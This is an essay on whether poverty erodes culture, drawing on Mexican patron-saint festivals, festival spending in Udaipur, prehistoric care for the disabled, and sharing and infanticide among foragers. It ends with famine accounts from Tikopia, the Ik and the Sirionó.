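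But the villagers ate the festival food, and they would have needed to eat on those days anyway. Poorer families may have eaten better than usual. The mezcal and fireworks, a quarter of the budget, were worth about six and a half days of food, or less than 2% of a year's supply. So the festivals took 7% of the village's food if the meals are counted, and less than 2% if they aren't. Studies of festival spending usually report something like the higher figure, which reflects the burden on a sponsor who has to find the money but overstates the loss to the village.

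Sponsoring a festival was a heavy burden on a household that year, but its turn came only every six to eight years. Some men wanted to sponsor for the prestige, while others gave in to social pressure and sometimes physical force. Since most households paid in the end, those within a village would not have differed much in how much they spent on festivals. Spending could differ between villages, however, if the same festival was more expensive in one than in another.

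### When the saint's day falls at planting time

Montero and Yang found an unplanned difference of this kind. Saints' days fall throughout the year, and the best dates for planting and harvesting maize vary with the local climate. In some places the festival comes just when people need their time and money for the fields, while in others it comes in a slack season. If chance alone decided which places had the bad timing, comparing the two groups shows its effect, which researchers call a natural experiment.

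They studied 1,593 municipalities in the part of Mexico that was once New Spain. They counted a festival as badly timed if it fell in the 30 days before the best planting date or the 30 days after the best harvest date, which was true of about 12% of municipalities. They then estimated

$$y_m = \alpha_s + \beta F_m + X_m'B + \varepsilon_m.$$

Here $y_m$ is an outcome in municipality $m$, such as income, and $F_m$ is 1 if the festival is badly timed and 0 if it isn't. The term $\alpha_s$ removes differences between Mexican states, $X_m$ includes rainfall, altitude, the season and the population in 1570, and $\varepsilon_m$ is everything else that affects the outcome. The main number is $\beta$, the difference bad timing makes to the outcome between otherwise similar municipalities in the same state.

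The comparison is valid only if sensible, prosperous villages didn't pick saints with convenient festival dates, and Montero and Yang have several reasons to think they didn't. The Spanish often chose the saint whose day it was when they arrived, or one who resembled a local god. In some oral histories, people drew the saint's name from a bowl. Festivals are no rarer in planting and harvest months than at other times. The two groups of places also had similar populations before the effects could have built up.

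A village could still have kept its saint but celebrated on a different day, so Montero and Yang used the official Catholic date rather than the date of the actual celebration. 84% of municipalities celebrate on exactly the official day. Montero and Yang also took planting and harvest dates from a model of soil and climate rather than from what farmers did.

Household income in 2010 was about 20% lower where the festival was badly timed, though the data are compatible with anything from about 5% to 30%. The gap appeared only for festivals in the month just before planting or just after harvest. Festivals a month or two further away had effects close to zero, as we would expect if the problem is a clash with farm work. Montero and Yang also shuffled the festival-timing labels at random 10,000 times and almost never got a result as strong as the real one.

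How could a few days of celebration make people so much poorer? Montero and Yang think that families who had just paid for a festival bought less seed and fertiliser, planted at the wrong time or saved less of the harvest. Poorer harvests then kept people in farming for longer while other places moved into better-paid work. The effect need not have been large in any one year. If income grows 0.1 percentage points more slowly for 200 years, it ends up at

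$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

of what it would have been. No villager would notice a difference of one part in a thousand.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the income gap. In places with badly timed festivals, maize yields, measured by the value of the crop, were about 7% lower, and the share of workers in farming was about 3 percentage points higher. Both differences fit the mechanism, but either could plausibly be due to chance.

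### What the festivals did to population

Montero and Yang's most useful result for value erosion is about population, because in a Malthusian world a village that wastes part of its harvest should end up with fewer people, not poorer ones. They think Mexico was probably Malthusian until the twentieth century. They found no difference in population density in 1570 or 1650 between places with badly timed festivals and other places, but by 1900 the places with badly timed festivals had fewer people. Their estimates imply that these places would have had 21% more people in 2010 if their festivals had been better timed.

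This is close to the evidence needed to separate the three hypotheses about culture. If the gap opened steadily between 1650 and 2010, the disadvantage was about 1.3% per generation. At that rate, two groups that started out equal would take about 13,000 years to reach a ratio of a thousand to one. The disadvantage was large enough to show up in a census, but selection would have needed longer than the history of farming to remove the custom.

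That calculation is rough. Municipalities with badly timed festivals sent more migrants abroad, so some of the missing people may be living in the United States. The calculation also assumes Malthusian conditions, which did not hold in the last century of the period.

Mexican villages whose festivals clashed with work could have solved the problem much faster by copying their neighbours, but they rarely changed patron saint. The known changes followed a flood, fire or earthquake, when people wanted a saint who would protect them from the next one. Some foragers avoided the conflict with work by keeping their storytelling for winter nights, whereas Mexican villagers had inherited their festival dates from a calendar that the Church had drawn up for other purposes.

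Religion may have helped to keep the dates in place, since devout villagers would be reluctant to move a saint's day to suit the maize crop. In surveys of about 4,800 people in 131 municipalities, Montero and Yang found that people were about a quarter of a standard deviation more religious where the festival was badly timed. One possible reason is that giving up time at harvest is a more convincing test of commitment than giving it up in a slack month. Another is that people in poorer places stay religious for longer.

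Montero and Yang measured social capital by how often people went to meetings of parents' associations, community improvement groups, political associations and the municipality. They did not measure trust, though the study is sometimes relevant to claims that festivals create it. People in places with badly timed festivals went to meetings more often, by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, except for political meetings. The results for both religion and meetings are of borderline statistical significance.

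Montero and Yang also found less inequality in these places, and suggest that closer communities may share more. I would not put much weight on that. The gap between better-paid and worse-paid workers was about 13% narrower, but income was also about 20% lower, and a gap measured in pesos shrinks when everyone earns less, even without any sharing.

This evidence concerns the timing of festivals, not whether to have them. Officials in only two municipalities said that theirs celebrates no patron saint, so there was no group without festivals to compare. A well-timed festival might benefit a village, and if so, a badly timed one could still be better than none. The Mexican evidence does show that a custom can persist for centuries despite a measurable disadvantage, as the weak selection hypothesis predicts.

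### Festivals on a dollar a day

Surveys of very poor people today give better information about household budgets than any historical source. In *The Economic Lives of the Poor*, Banerjee and Duflo (2007) used surveys from 13 countries. They counted people as extremely poor if they consumed less than $1.08 a day, at 1993 prices adjusted for price differences between countries.

Their most detailed survey covered 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a poor district in north-western India, where nearly half of the households were below this line. More than 99% of these extremely poor households had spent money on a wedding, a funeral or a religious festival in the past year. The median household spent 10% of its annual budget on these events. Another 5% went on alcohol and tobacco.

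Many of these people did not have enough to eat. Only 57% said their household had had enough food throughout the year, and in 37% of households the adults had gone a whole day without a meal at some point. In Udaipur's poor households, 65% of the men and 40% of the women were underweight, with a body mass index below the World Health Organization's standard cutoff of 18.5. Banerjee and Duflo calculate that a typical poor household could have spent up to 30% more on food if it had given up festivals, alcohol and tobacco.

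Even when extremely poor people spent more on food, only about half of the increase bought more calories, while the rest went on more expensive calories, such as rice or wheat instead of millet. Sugar was also popular. English labourers in the 1790s had made similar choices when they bought beer, tea and meat.

Udaipur is at the high end of the range. The comparable figure for Pakistan is 3.3% of the budget. In South Africa, 90% of extremely poor households spent something on festivals, but in Panama, Guatemala and Nicaragua few spent much. Part of the difference comes from the survey questions. The Udaipur survey had a separate question about food bought for festivals, but most of the others did not, so they probably missed a large part of the cost.

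Banerjee and Duflo suggest that some of the rest depends on what other entertainment people have. In Udaipur, 11% of extremely poor households owned a radio and none owned a television. In Nicaragua, more than half of the rural poor had a radio and about a fifth had a television, and very few reported any spending on festivals. If festivals are partly what people do for fun when they have no television, it would be odd to call them a luxury that only comfortable societies can afford. The pattern is not consistent, though, since poor people in cities are much more likely than villagers to own a television but don't spend less on festivals.

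Some of the 10% is productive in the sense that matters for selection, which is leaving descendants. It includes weddings, for example. A family that refused to pay for any would save money but might have trouble finding spouses for its children, and so have fewer grandchildren.

In *Poverty and Public Celebrations in Rural India* (2001), the economist Vijayendra Rao studied why poor families in southern India spend money on celebrations. He argues that celebrations let families maintain their reputations and the obligations that connect them to other families, and that they are also contests for status.

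These functions have different implications for value erosion. If celebrating keeps up a family's claim on its neighbours' help, a family that stops saves money now but may get no help in the next emergency. In a status contest, each family has to spend more because the others do, and all of them might be better off if everyone spent half as much. Competition then pushes people to spend more on culture than they would like, even when they are hungry, rather than stripping culture away. In the fable of the rats, by contrast, the only way to compete is to produce more food.

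Households in Udaipur are an imperfect stand-in for people in Malthusian equilibrium because they are about as poor but live in different circumstances. Nearly all of them own some land, but only 19% depend mainly on farming it. For 74%, the main source of income is casual labour, and in 60% of the poorest households someone had left for part of the year to find work. A medieval family that lost a tenth of its harvest had fewer other ways to get by. Modern medicine and public schooling also change what a little extra money does for a child, and India's population was growing quickly at the time, so births and deaths were far from balanced.

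They can borrow as well, at a price. About two-thirds of the extremely poor households in Udaipur had a loan, and informal lenders charged them an average of 3.84% a month. Compounded over a year, that comes to

$$1.0384^{12} - 1 \approx 57\%.$$

A family that borrowed its whole festival budget for a year, 10% of its annual spending, would therefore have to repay almost 16%. Borrowing lets people hold a wedding in a bad year, but they pay more for it in later years.

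The survey is strong evidence against the idea that people near subsistence spend all their spare money on food. It is much weaker evidence about selection, because it doesn't compare the number of surviving children in households that celebrated more and less. Even if households that celebrated less raised more children, the difference could be too small for a single survey to detect.

### Does scarcity make people more religious?

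Across modern societies, religion tends to be stronger where people are poorer, the opposite of what we would expect if poverty wore away everything that doesn't help people survive. Montero and Yang cite studies in which religion is weaker in richer countries, and others in which education made people more secular. They expect poverty to slow the decline of religion, which is one of their explanations for why the Mexican villages whose festivals coincide with planting or harvest are more devout.

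However, religious belief and spending on religion may not rise and fall together. People who fear for the harvest may pray more and feast less, and in a famine they may have no food for a feast. Studies of income and religion mostly measure how religious people are, but value erosion depends on how much food and time they give up for religion.

Research on Ramadan, the month when Muslims fast during daylight, addresses this trade-off more directly. The number of hours in the daily fast differs between countries and from year to year. Montero and Yang cite work by Filipe Campante and David Yanagizawa-Drott, who found that when the daily fast is longer, economic growth in Muslim countries is slower but people report greater well-being. The argument about value erosion concerns practices like this, which lower output but which people still seem to be glad of.

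Comparisons between societies also face what anthropologists call Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Societies inherit customs from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Suppose ten desert peoples all worship a strict rain god, and all descend from one people who already had that god. The god may have arisen only once, for reasons unconnected with rain, so the ten cases are not strong evidence that drought produces strict gods.

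A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If a sample has $n$ societies in families of $k$ related ones, and the correlation between members of the same family is $\rho$, the sample is worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent societies. With 100 societies in families of ten and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 18. A researcher who treats them as 100 will think the result is far more certain than it is.

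Banerjee and Duflo's comparison has the same problem. The three countries where they found little festival spending, Panama, Guatemala and Nicaragua, are all in Central America and share a good deal of history. They may be closer to one observation than to three, which makes it harder to tell whether radios or something else about the region replaced festivals there.

Montero and Yang's comparison is less exposed to this problem because it is between municipalities in the same state, whose people share a religion, a staple crop and a colonial past. Neighbouring villages had much the same customs, but each got its saint more or less by accident. Montero and Yang also recalculated their margins of error to allow for similarities between places within 100 kilometres of each other, and the margins barely changed.

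## Did poverty weaken kinship, sharing and care?

A villager who pays for a festival gets a good meal and perhaps some prestige, but someone who feeds a paralysed relative for years gets much less in return. If the value erosion argument is right, this kind of care should be among the first practices to disappear, because a family that abandoned its disabled members would have more food for its healthy children.

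Some diseases mark the bones of people who live with them for a long time, so archaeologists can look for signs of such care.

### A paralysed man in Neolithic Vietnam

The burials at Man Bac, in northern Vietnam, date from about 2066 to 1523 BC and come from a community that farmed and foraged. One skeleton, known as Burial 9 or M9, belonged to a man who died in his twenties. Oxenham, Tilley and colleagues (2009), in *Paralysis and severe disability requiring intensive care in Neolithic Asia*, concluded that he probably had Klippel–Feil syndrome, in which bones of the spine are fused from birth. It had paralysed his lower body, and possibly his arms, while he was a child. For at least the last ten years of his life, he would have depended on other people for everything.

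Lorna Tilley built a general method, the "bioarchaeology of care", for drawing conclusions from skeletons like this one. Tilley, in *Tender hands*, describes four stages:

1. Record the skeleton, the grave and what is known about how people lived there, and diagnose the disease if possible.
2. Use modern medicine to work out what the disease did to the person, and what he or she could have managed alone in that setting. If the person probably couldn't have survived without help, infer care.
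3. Work out what the care must have included, how many people may have given it and for how long.
4. Ask what the care suggests about the community and about the person who received it.

The second stage relies on the fact that human bodies work as they did 4,000 years ago. A bedridden man then needed someone to feed him, wash him and turn him over regularly, as he would now. Southwell-Wright, Gowland and Powell, in *Introduction*, note that M9's skeleton has no fractures and no damage from pressure sores, which suggests that his carers did this well. His long survival is stronger evidence of good care, since many sores never reach the bone. Tilley and Oxenham, in *Survival against the odds*, conclude that his community must have looked after him continuously.

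Nobody knows how many hours this took, but we can estimate it roughly. If M9 ate 1,500 kilocalories a day and his carers produced food at the foragers' average of 729 kilocalories per hour of work, feeding him took about two hours a day. Assuming he also needed two hours of nursing a day, the total over ten years comes to about 15,000 hours, slightly more than the Sungir beads took. If his carers produced food as efficiently as the average horticulturalist, the total was nearer 10,000. Unlike beadmaking, nursing couldn't be put off until winter evenings, because M9 needed it every day, even at harvest.

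It is less clear that Man Bac was near subsistence. Oxenham, Hiep and colleagues, in *Identity and Community Structure in Neolithic Man Bac, Northern Vietnam*, report poor teeth and many signs of physical stress, and *High prevalence of adult and nonadult scurvy* (2024) links scurvy at the site to shorter lives. But people can be sickly without being short of food, and scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, not calories. The large share of children in the cemetery also implies that women had 6.8 children on average and that the population was growing by 4.3% a year, faster even than the Tsimane, though that estimate may well be too high. If the settlers had land to spare, a family could have nursed M9 without raising fewer children.

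### How common was such care?

Some disabled people survived in harsher conditions. Tilley's *Annotated bibliography of archaeological reports* describes a boy of about 15 who died 7,500 years ago in what is now Florida. He had spina bifida, which seems to have made him gradually lose feeling and movement, and a long-lasting infection in one leg. His people moved with the seasons, so others probably had to help him travel or carry him.

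Enslaved people on an eighteenth-century Jamaican plantation had very little to spare, but a man of 20 to 25 who may have been paraplegic survived among them. Southwell-Wright and colleagues report that the other enslaved people buried him in a coffin close to the houses and put a lock above it. Local people who watched the excavation said such locks kept the spirit of the dead in the ground. His neighbours may have both looked after him and feared him.

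*Caring for people with disability and human growth* reports that Tilley's book describes 38 such cases, dating from 1.77 million years ago to the seventeenth century. She considers them a very small fraction of the thousands of published skeletons that show survival with a serious disability.

These cases can't show how often people refused to help, however many are found. A paralysed child whose family abandoned him would have died within days, too soon for disuse to waste his bones, so his skeleton might look to an archaeologist much like any other child's. Cases of care are therefore much easier to find than refusals. Tilley accepts that nobody can know how common care was in any prehistoric community.

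### Does survival prove compassion?

The best-known critique of this research is Dettwyler's *Can paleopathology provide evidence for "compassion"?* (1991). She argued that skeletons don't show why people helped someone or what that person's life was like. She thought archaeologists relied on unstated assumptions, for example that disabled people contribute nothing and that keeping them alive is always right.

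The assumption that people who needed care contributed nothing is sometimes wrong. A woman who died about 26,600 years ago at Dolní Věstonice, in what is now the Czech Republic, had a congenital bone disorder and survived several severe illnesses as a child, when she must have needed care. But her strong limb bones and badly worn arm joints suggest that as an adult she walked long distances and carried heavy loads. Her work may have made up for the care her family gave her.

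Others doubt that some of the survivors needed help at all. Science News' *Care-Worn Fossils* reports a dispute about a nearly toothless Neanderthal from France. The researchers who described the jaw thought that companions must have helped with food. David DeGusta replied that wild monkeys and apes survive equally bad tooth loss, and that there is no evidence that healthy animals keep them alive. This is a good objection to inferring care from missing teeth, since a toothless adult can still look for soft food, but it doesn't apply to M9, who couldn't walk and so couldn't even fetch water.

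Dettwyler's point about motives does apply to M9. His relatives may have loved him, but they may also have feared his ghost or their neighbours' disapproval. Selection acts on the food and hours people give up, whatever their reason, so his case counts against the view that poor people drop every activity that brings no material benefit. It is weaker evidence that love survived, because his relatives could have cared for him out of fear alone.

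### Sharing as insurance

Most sharing among poor people involves partners who might be able to return the favour. The Ju/'hoansi exchanged gifts with partners, usually after a delay, in a system called *hxaro*. The gifts were small and economically unimportant (Cathryn Townsend, Athena Aktipis and Lee Cronk, Anthropology News, 2021). Polly Wiessner found that they mainly served to set up relationships of mutual aid. When food or water ran short in one place, people could ask partners who lived far away for help.

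The distance is what makes this good insurance. Suppose a drought covers the whole region in a fraction $q$ of years. In other years, food fails in each place with probability $p$, independently of the other places. Someone who can turn to $n$ places, including home, has nowhere to go with probability

$$P = q + (1-q)p^n.$$

If $p$ is 10% and regional droughts never happen, a person with no partners goes hungry one year in ten. With partners in three other places, that falls to one year in 10,000. But if a regional drought comes one year in fifty, the risk can't fall below 2%, however many partners the person has. A partner in the next camp is also of little use, because when the rains fail for one, they will probably fail for both.

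Maasai herders have a similar arrangement called *osotua*, in which partners give livestock to one another after losses from drought, disease or theft. The gifts create no debt, but they keep alive someone who may be able to help the giver later.

This kind of sharing benefits the giver, so we should expect competition to preserve it. But that benefit doesn't explain why anyone would feed M9, who would never have livestock or a good hunting season to share in return. His carers might have been insuring themselves in a broader sense, since people who live where the disabled get care can hope for it if they become disabled themselves.

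Sharing often does less for people who can't reciprocate. *Sharing-based social capital associated with harvest production and wealth* found that in one Canadian Arctic settlement, reciprocal sharing took place mainly among the most productive hunters. It found very little evidence that sharing made up for a household's poverty.

The Hadza share more widely. *Hadza meat sharing* (2001) found that their sharing does not fit the theory that hunters give meat away to get some back later. In PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, the researcher Stibbard-Hawkes says the Hadza give away much of their food but are no more generous than other people. If people demand a share and are hard to refuse, as among the Ju/'hoansi, even someone with nothing to give in return may eat.

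Hxaro eventually declined, but not because the Ju/'hoansi became poorer. Wiessner compared data from the mid-1970s with her surveys from 1996 to 2018, and the University of Utah reports that the system had essentially collapsed as money came into use. People could buy things from a shop without maintaining a relationship with anyone. Townsend and colleagues cite a similar change among Maasai households, which did less to restock other people's herds as they became more involved in markets.

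### Do people share more where food is less secure?

If poverty weakens sharing, the societies with the most frequent shortages should share least. Carol Ember, Ian Skoggard and colleagues tested this in *Our Better Nature* (2018), using anthropologists' descriptions of societies around the world. They defined sharing as the "noncoerced giving of aid" between households, so taxes and tribute didn't count.

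According to Skoggard's summary of the study in Anthropology News (2019), all societies share to some extent, for example by feeding guests, but those with chronic scarcity, or with floods and droughts that destroy food supplies, have more seasonal sharing of food and labour. The researchers think that sharing protects individual households in unpredictable environments. A follow-up, *Resource Stress Predicts Changes in Religious Belief and Increases in Sharing Behavior*, covered 96 societies and found that scarcity directly predicted more sharing. People under more resource stress were also more likely to believe that gods control the weather, but this belief didn't explain why they shared more.

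In *The evolution of daily food sharing*, Ringen, Duda and Jaeggi (2019) note that daily sharing between households, by contrast, was unrelated to natural hazards in the earlier study and occurred in only about a third of its societies. They suggest that it protects against daily bad luck, such as an unsuccessful hunt. This fits their own finding that daily sharing is less common among people who store food, keep animals or trade for food. To deal with Galton's problem, they used a family tree of human populations based on genes and languages.

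These results fit the idea that culture gives people an advantage, but they don't show that families who shared left more descendants. Societies that shared too little may instead have broken up before anyone could describe them, or people in dangerous places may have learned what works. *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables*, however, found no such pattern in its own comparison across continents.

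*Environmental heterogeneity and commodity sharing in smallholder agroecosystems* found that farming households gave most just after the harvest, when they had food in store, and that richer households gave more than they received. A risky environment may teach people to share, but even where the custom is strong, they don't necessarily give most when they are hungriest, because they need to have something to give.

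### Killing children and the old

Other poor people killed or abandoned those who depended on them. In *Ache Life History* (1996), the anthropologists Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado reconstructed how the Aché of Paraguay had lived in the forest before they settled on reservations in the 1970s. Aché told them that bands had killed children, particularly orphans, and had killed or left behind old people who could no longer keep up. They were recalling earlier years, so the details may be unreliable. But their accounts were about their own relatives, which makes them more credible than a traveller's rumours about a neighbouring tribe.

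Among the Hiwi of Venezuela, infanticide, especially of girls, caused more deaths than any other kind of violence between Hiwi. Hawks, in *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers*, quotes a comparison by Hill and colleagues of yearly deaths from homicide and war:

| People | Deaths from homicide and war per year |
|---|---|
| Hiwi, before contact | 1 in 100 people |
| Aché, before contact | 1 in 200 people |
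| Hadza | 1 in 2,500 people |
| Ju/'hoansi | 1 in 3,000 people |

Colonial governments may have suppressed wars in Africa, but infanticide and killings within the group were also much rarer among the African foragers. Hill and colleagues take this as a sign of real cultural differences.

Poverty does not explain these differences well. The Aché ate more than any other group in Clark's comparison, while the Ju/'hoansi were often hungry. Yet the Aché were more violent, and they told Hill and Hurtado about killing orphans. The Aché may have been short of something other than food. When a band moves camp often, someone has to carry each small child, and an orphan has no parent to do it.

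The Arctic is the other well-known case. Knud Rasmussen, who travelled among the Netsilik Inuit of northern Canada in the 1920s, reported that families killed some of their newborn daughters. Other visitors wrote that travelling families left some old people behind, and that some old people asked their relatives to help them die. Men did most of the hunting, so parents may have expected a son to feed them in old age, much like the widows in DeLong's account.

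This may have been less common than observers reported. They often inferred the killing of girls from censuses that listed more boys than girls. But if girls married young and the census-taker counted wives as women, the census could have listed fewer girls than boys even if nobody had killed any. Stories about the old are even harder to check, because after enough retelling, people can mistake one memorable death for a custom.

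Arithmetic also limits how many girls a people could kill for long. If a population would otherwise grow by a fraction $g$ a year, and a generation lasts 25 years, the largest share of newborn girls it can lose without shrinking is

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+g)^{25}}.$$

At 1.1% a year, the average for the hunter-gatherers in Gurven and Davison's sample, $f$ is about 24%. At the Ju/'hoansi's 0.2%, it is 5%. A mother who loses a newborn can often become pregnant again sooner, so the true limits are somewhat higher. But a report that a people regularly killed half of their daughters must be exaggerated, or describe an exceptional time or a population that was dying out or taking in women from elsewhere.

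### Values that are absent and values that need overrides

A mother who can nurse only one child might kill a newborn to save its two-year-old brother. She might love both and have no way to keep both alive, so the killing doesn't show that she places no value on babies.

To put this more exactly, suppose a family helps a dependent member only when

$$vb > c,$$

where $b$ is the benefit of the help, $c$ is what it costs the rest of the family and $v$ is how much weight the family gives to the dependent person. If the value is absent, $v$ is zero and the family never helps. If $v$ is positive, the family may still refuse in a hungry year, when $c$ is high, but it will help again when food is plentiful. Someone who visits only in the hungry year can't tell the two families apart.

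Other evidence can help, though none of it is conclusive:

| Evidence | Why it suggests that need overrode the value | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| People mourn the dead person | They grieve for someone who mattered to them | Custom requires a show of grief |
| Rules limit who may kill, whom and when | Killing is normally wrong | The rules exist to prevent feuds |
| People make excuses | They think the act needs justifying | They are talking to a disapproving outsider |
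| Care returns in better years | They help again once they can afford to | Outsiders have brought new pressure or new resources |

When people resume helping each other after a period of hardship, that is usually the best evidence that they still valued it, because helping takes more food and work than making excuses. The Maasai and the Ik of Uganda both resumed sharing after famines in which it had broken down, so hunger seems to have suppressed their generosity without destroying it.

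The Aché and Hiwi are harder to classify. Hunger alone doesn't seem to explain the killings, because it would have concentrated them in lean seasons and led Hiwi families to kill about as many sons as daughters. The greater danger to girls suggests that parents gave them less weight or expected less help from them later. The killing of orphans suggests that a child's safety depended heavily on having parents, and that other adults' concern was often too weak to protect a child who had lost them. The evidence fits care that was unequal rather than absent, since $v$ can be high for one child and low for another in the same camp.

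The distinction also depends on better years arriving. If $c$ stays high for generations, a family whose concern is slightly too weak to justify helping behaves the same as a family that has none. Selection doesn't act against a feeling that never affects behavior, but children who never see their parents care for a disabled relative can't learn to do so from their example.

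## What happened to culture during famine?

Most of the people described so far were chronically poor but not starving. Famine is a harsher test, because when food runs out, nearly everything else a family does competes with staying alive. But a custom dropped during a famine counts as value erosion only if it stays lost after the food returns. A village that cancels its feast for two hungry years and then holds it again has merely suspended the custom.

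### How sharing shrinks

The best-known general account of social life in famines comes from the anthropologist Robert Dirks (1980), in *Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine*. Dirks surveyed historical and ethnographic reports and found much the same sequence in very different societies. He divided it into three stages, alarm, resistance and exhaustion, which he took from Hans Selye's theory of how the body reacts to prolonged stress. Thomas, Paine and Brenton later renamed the stages and merged them with another review of the same subject. Their combined account is roughly as follows:

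| Stage | Getting food | Sharing | Leaders and ritual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | People work harder, try new sources of food and stockpile | More than usual, and with more distant contacts | People look to leaders for solutions, and sometimes riot |
| Resistance | People prefer light work that pays off quickly, and hide their stores | Mostly with close relatives or the household; the poor, the chronically ill and the old lose out | Leaders who claim special contact with the supernatural gain power |
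| Exhaustion | People save energy, and individuals hoard | Unequal even within households; some families abandon or sell children | Leaders have little left to do, and much ritual stops |

When a shortage begins, people visit, lend and give more than they did before, rather than dropping their obligations to one another. Later, as stores run low, each gift becomes more dangerous to the giver. Starving people also slow down and save their remaining energy for finding food.

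Dirks's cases included the famines among the Ik of Uganda and the Tikopia of the Solomon Islands, so these illustrate his model but aren't independent tests of it. The sequence is also partly a composite, because few observers have followed one community from before a famine until after it. Thomas and colleagues call for more studies that do this. They also repeat Dirks's warning that the alarm stage can look very much like an ordinary hungry season.

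Some more recent famines fit the early stages well. *Facing famine*, a study of Somalia in 2011 by Maxwell, Majid and colleagues (2016), found that social connections were important to how well people coped, but that these networks could not always sustain their members. *Music and the politics of famine* cites research that blames many of the deaths on international banking rules, which stopped people from sending money to their relatives, so unwillingness to share was not the only reason the networks fell short.

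The same article reports that people in Jonglei and Warrap, two states in South Sudan, expect extended families to share food until none is left. In Warrap, chiefs' courts have made paternal families redistribute food to their hungriest members, and songs shame families whose relatives go hungry. People evidently still sing when food is short, and the songs may help hungry relatives get food.

### Tikopia, 1952–53

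The anthropologist Raymond Firth lived on Tikopia, a small Polynesian island, in 1928–29. He returned with James Spillius in 1952, soon after a hurricane had wrecked the island's crops, and a second hurricane followed in 1953. Tikopia is one of the best-documented cases because Firth could compare the famine with his own detailed notes from his first stay.

*Social Change in Tikopia* (Firth, 1959) describes a large increase in theft during the famine. People stole from one another's gardens, and chiefs condemned the thieves at public assemblies. Households hid cooked food or locked it in boxes, and often left someone at home to guard it. They frequently worried less about strangers than about relatives, who could normally walk in and help themselves.

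Manners survived better than generosity. Hosts still received visitors with the usual courtesies but no longer fed them. Within the household, usually parents and their children, people went on sharing fully even at the worst point. Closely related households also pooled their supplies and cooked in a single oven, though mainly where food was scarce but not desperately so. This is close to Dirks's resistance stage. People shared with fewer others, but the island did not reach the point at which families break up. We don't know whether it would have reached that point without the relief food the colonial government sent.

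Ritual shrank as well. The largest set of rites was the Work of the Gods, a seasonal cycle in which the chiefs renewed sacred canoes and temples and offered food to their gods. *A study in ritual modification* (Firth and Spillius, 1963) compares the cycle in 1929 and 1952. The chiefs kept it going during the famine, but they shortened it and offered less food. Believers expected the rites to bring good harvests, which gave the chiefs a reason to continue them.

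Spillius also noticed that families were holding fewer ceremonies to mark the stages of childhood. In his notes from 1952–53, he attributed this partly to a lack of resources during the famine. But much of the island had also become Christian, and young men had begun to leave for paid work. A family that skipped a ceremony in 1952 may have been saving food or may no longer have believed in the ceremony.

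### The Ik and "the loveless people"

The most famous claim that hunger destroyed a culture concerns the Ik, who live in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull worked there between 1964 and 1967. In *The Mountain People* (1972) he called them "the loveless people" and described parents who abandoned children, relatives who snatched food from one another and ritual that had almost died out. Margaret Mead praised the book, Richard Dawkins cited the Ik's selfishness in *The Selfish Gene*, and the Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it.

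Turnbull's explanation was close to the value erosion argument. He thought chronic scarcity had produced a selfish culture, which the Ik now passed on like any other. He recommended that the authorities round them up and scatter them in groups of about ten, too far away to return, so that the culture would disappear.

The linguist Bernd Heine visited the Ik in 1983 and found them so unlike the people in Turnbull's book that at times he felt he was "dealing with an entirely different people". He reported that Turnbull knew the language poorly, that one of the men who taught it to him was not Ik, and that outsiders headed three of the six villages Turnbull studied.

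Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues tested Ik generosity with the Dictator Game (*Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, 2020). They gave each player 2,000 Uganda shillings, about a day's local wage, in twenty coins. The player could keep the money or give any part of it to another member of the community. Neither would learn who the other was, so a selfish player did not need to worry about reputation.

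The 120 players came from 18 villages, and 30 of them played each of four versions:

1. The player heard only the basic rules.
2. The player heard that the recipient was in need, for example old and hungry.
3. The player first answered questions about the *kíʝáwika*, earth spirits who are said to punish people who don't share.
4. The player answered the questions about spirits and also heard that the recipient was in need.

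With only the basic rules, players gave away 23.3% of the money on average. When they knew the recipient was in need, they gave 27.8%, but the difference could easily be due to chance, as could the effect of the spirits alone. (The 27.8% is a correction by Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2021) to the figure in the original paper.) Only the fourth version clearly raised giving, and the published averages and regression imply that it rose to roughly 40%.

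Townsend and colleagues conclude that the Ik are about as generous as people elsewhere. That seems slightly too favourable. Across all four versions of the game, the most common choice was to give nothing. Under the basic rules, the Ik gave 12 percentage points less on average than players in 17 comparable studies from other societies, who gave 35.4%. The Ik count as normal because the expected range for a new study was 19% to 52%, which few societies would fall outside.

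But the game may be a poor measure of how the Ik treat one another. Cash is scarce in their villages, and people associate it with buying and selling, whereas they share food and housing. The Ju/'hoansi also give little in such games but share constantly in daily life. Cathryn Townsend spent 2016 with the Ik and saw households share food every day. People told her that they share more in the dry months, which they call the hunger season. One community had permanently taken in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, neighbours who often raid Ik villages. I trust these observations more than the game.

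Townsend and colleagues think Turnbull mistook the behaviour of starving people for Ik culture, but they don't say he invented what he saw. Drought and famine struck in 1965–66, and several children and old people he knew died. Anthropology News adds that a new national park had cut the Ik off from rich hunting grounds, which left them with fewer other sources of food.

If Turnbull described the famine accurately, the Ik lost nearly all their generosity and later recovered it, which is strong evidence that such losses can be temporary. If he was as unreliable as Heine thought, they may never have lost so much, and the case shows less about recovery. Either way, it is poor evidence that scarcity made selfishness permanent. Townsend and colleagues put the recovery at under 50 years, but if Heine was right about the people he met, it took at most 17. The Ik had also gone through another famine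 and a cholera epidemic in 1981, two years before Heine's visit.

### The Sirionó

The anthropologist Allan Holmberg lived with the Sirionó of eastern Bolivia in the early 1940s and thought that constant anxiety about food dominated their lives. In *Nomads of the Long Bow* (1950), he described them quarrelling over meat and sometimes eating at night to avoid sharing it. They had few ornaments, no musical instruments and little ritual, and they carried burning sticks from camp to camp because they could not make fire. Readers could easily assume that hunger had kept the Sirionó from ever developing much culture.

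Later scholars, including the anthropologist Allyn Stearman, argued that Holmberg had met the survivors of a disaster. Smallpox and influenza had killed most of the Sirionó in the decades before he arrived, and ranchers and soldiers had hunted them or forced them to work. If this is right, the simplicity of their culture was recent, and hunger was only one of its causes.

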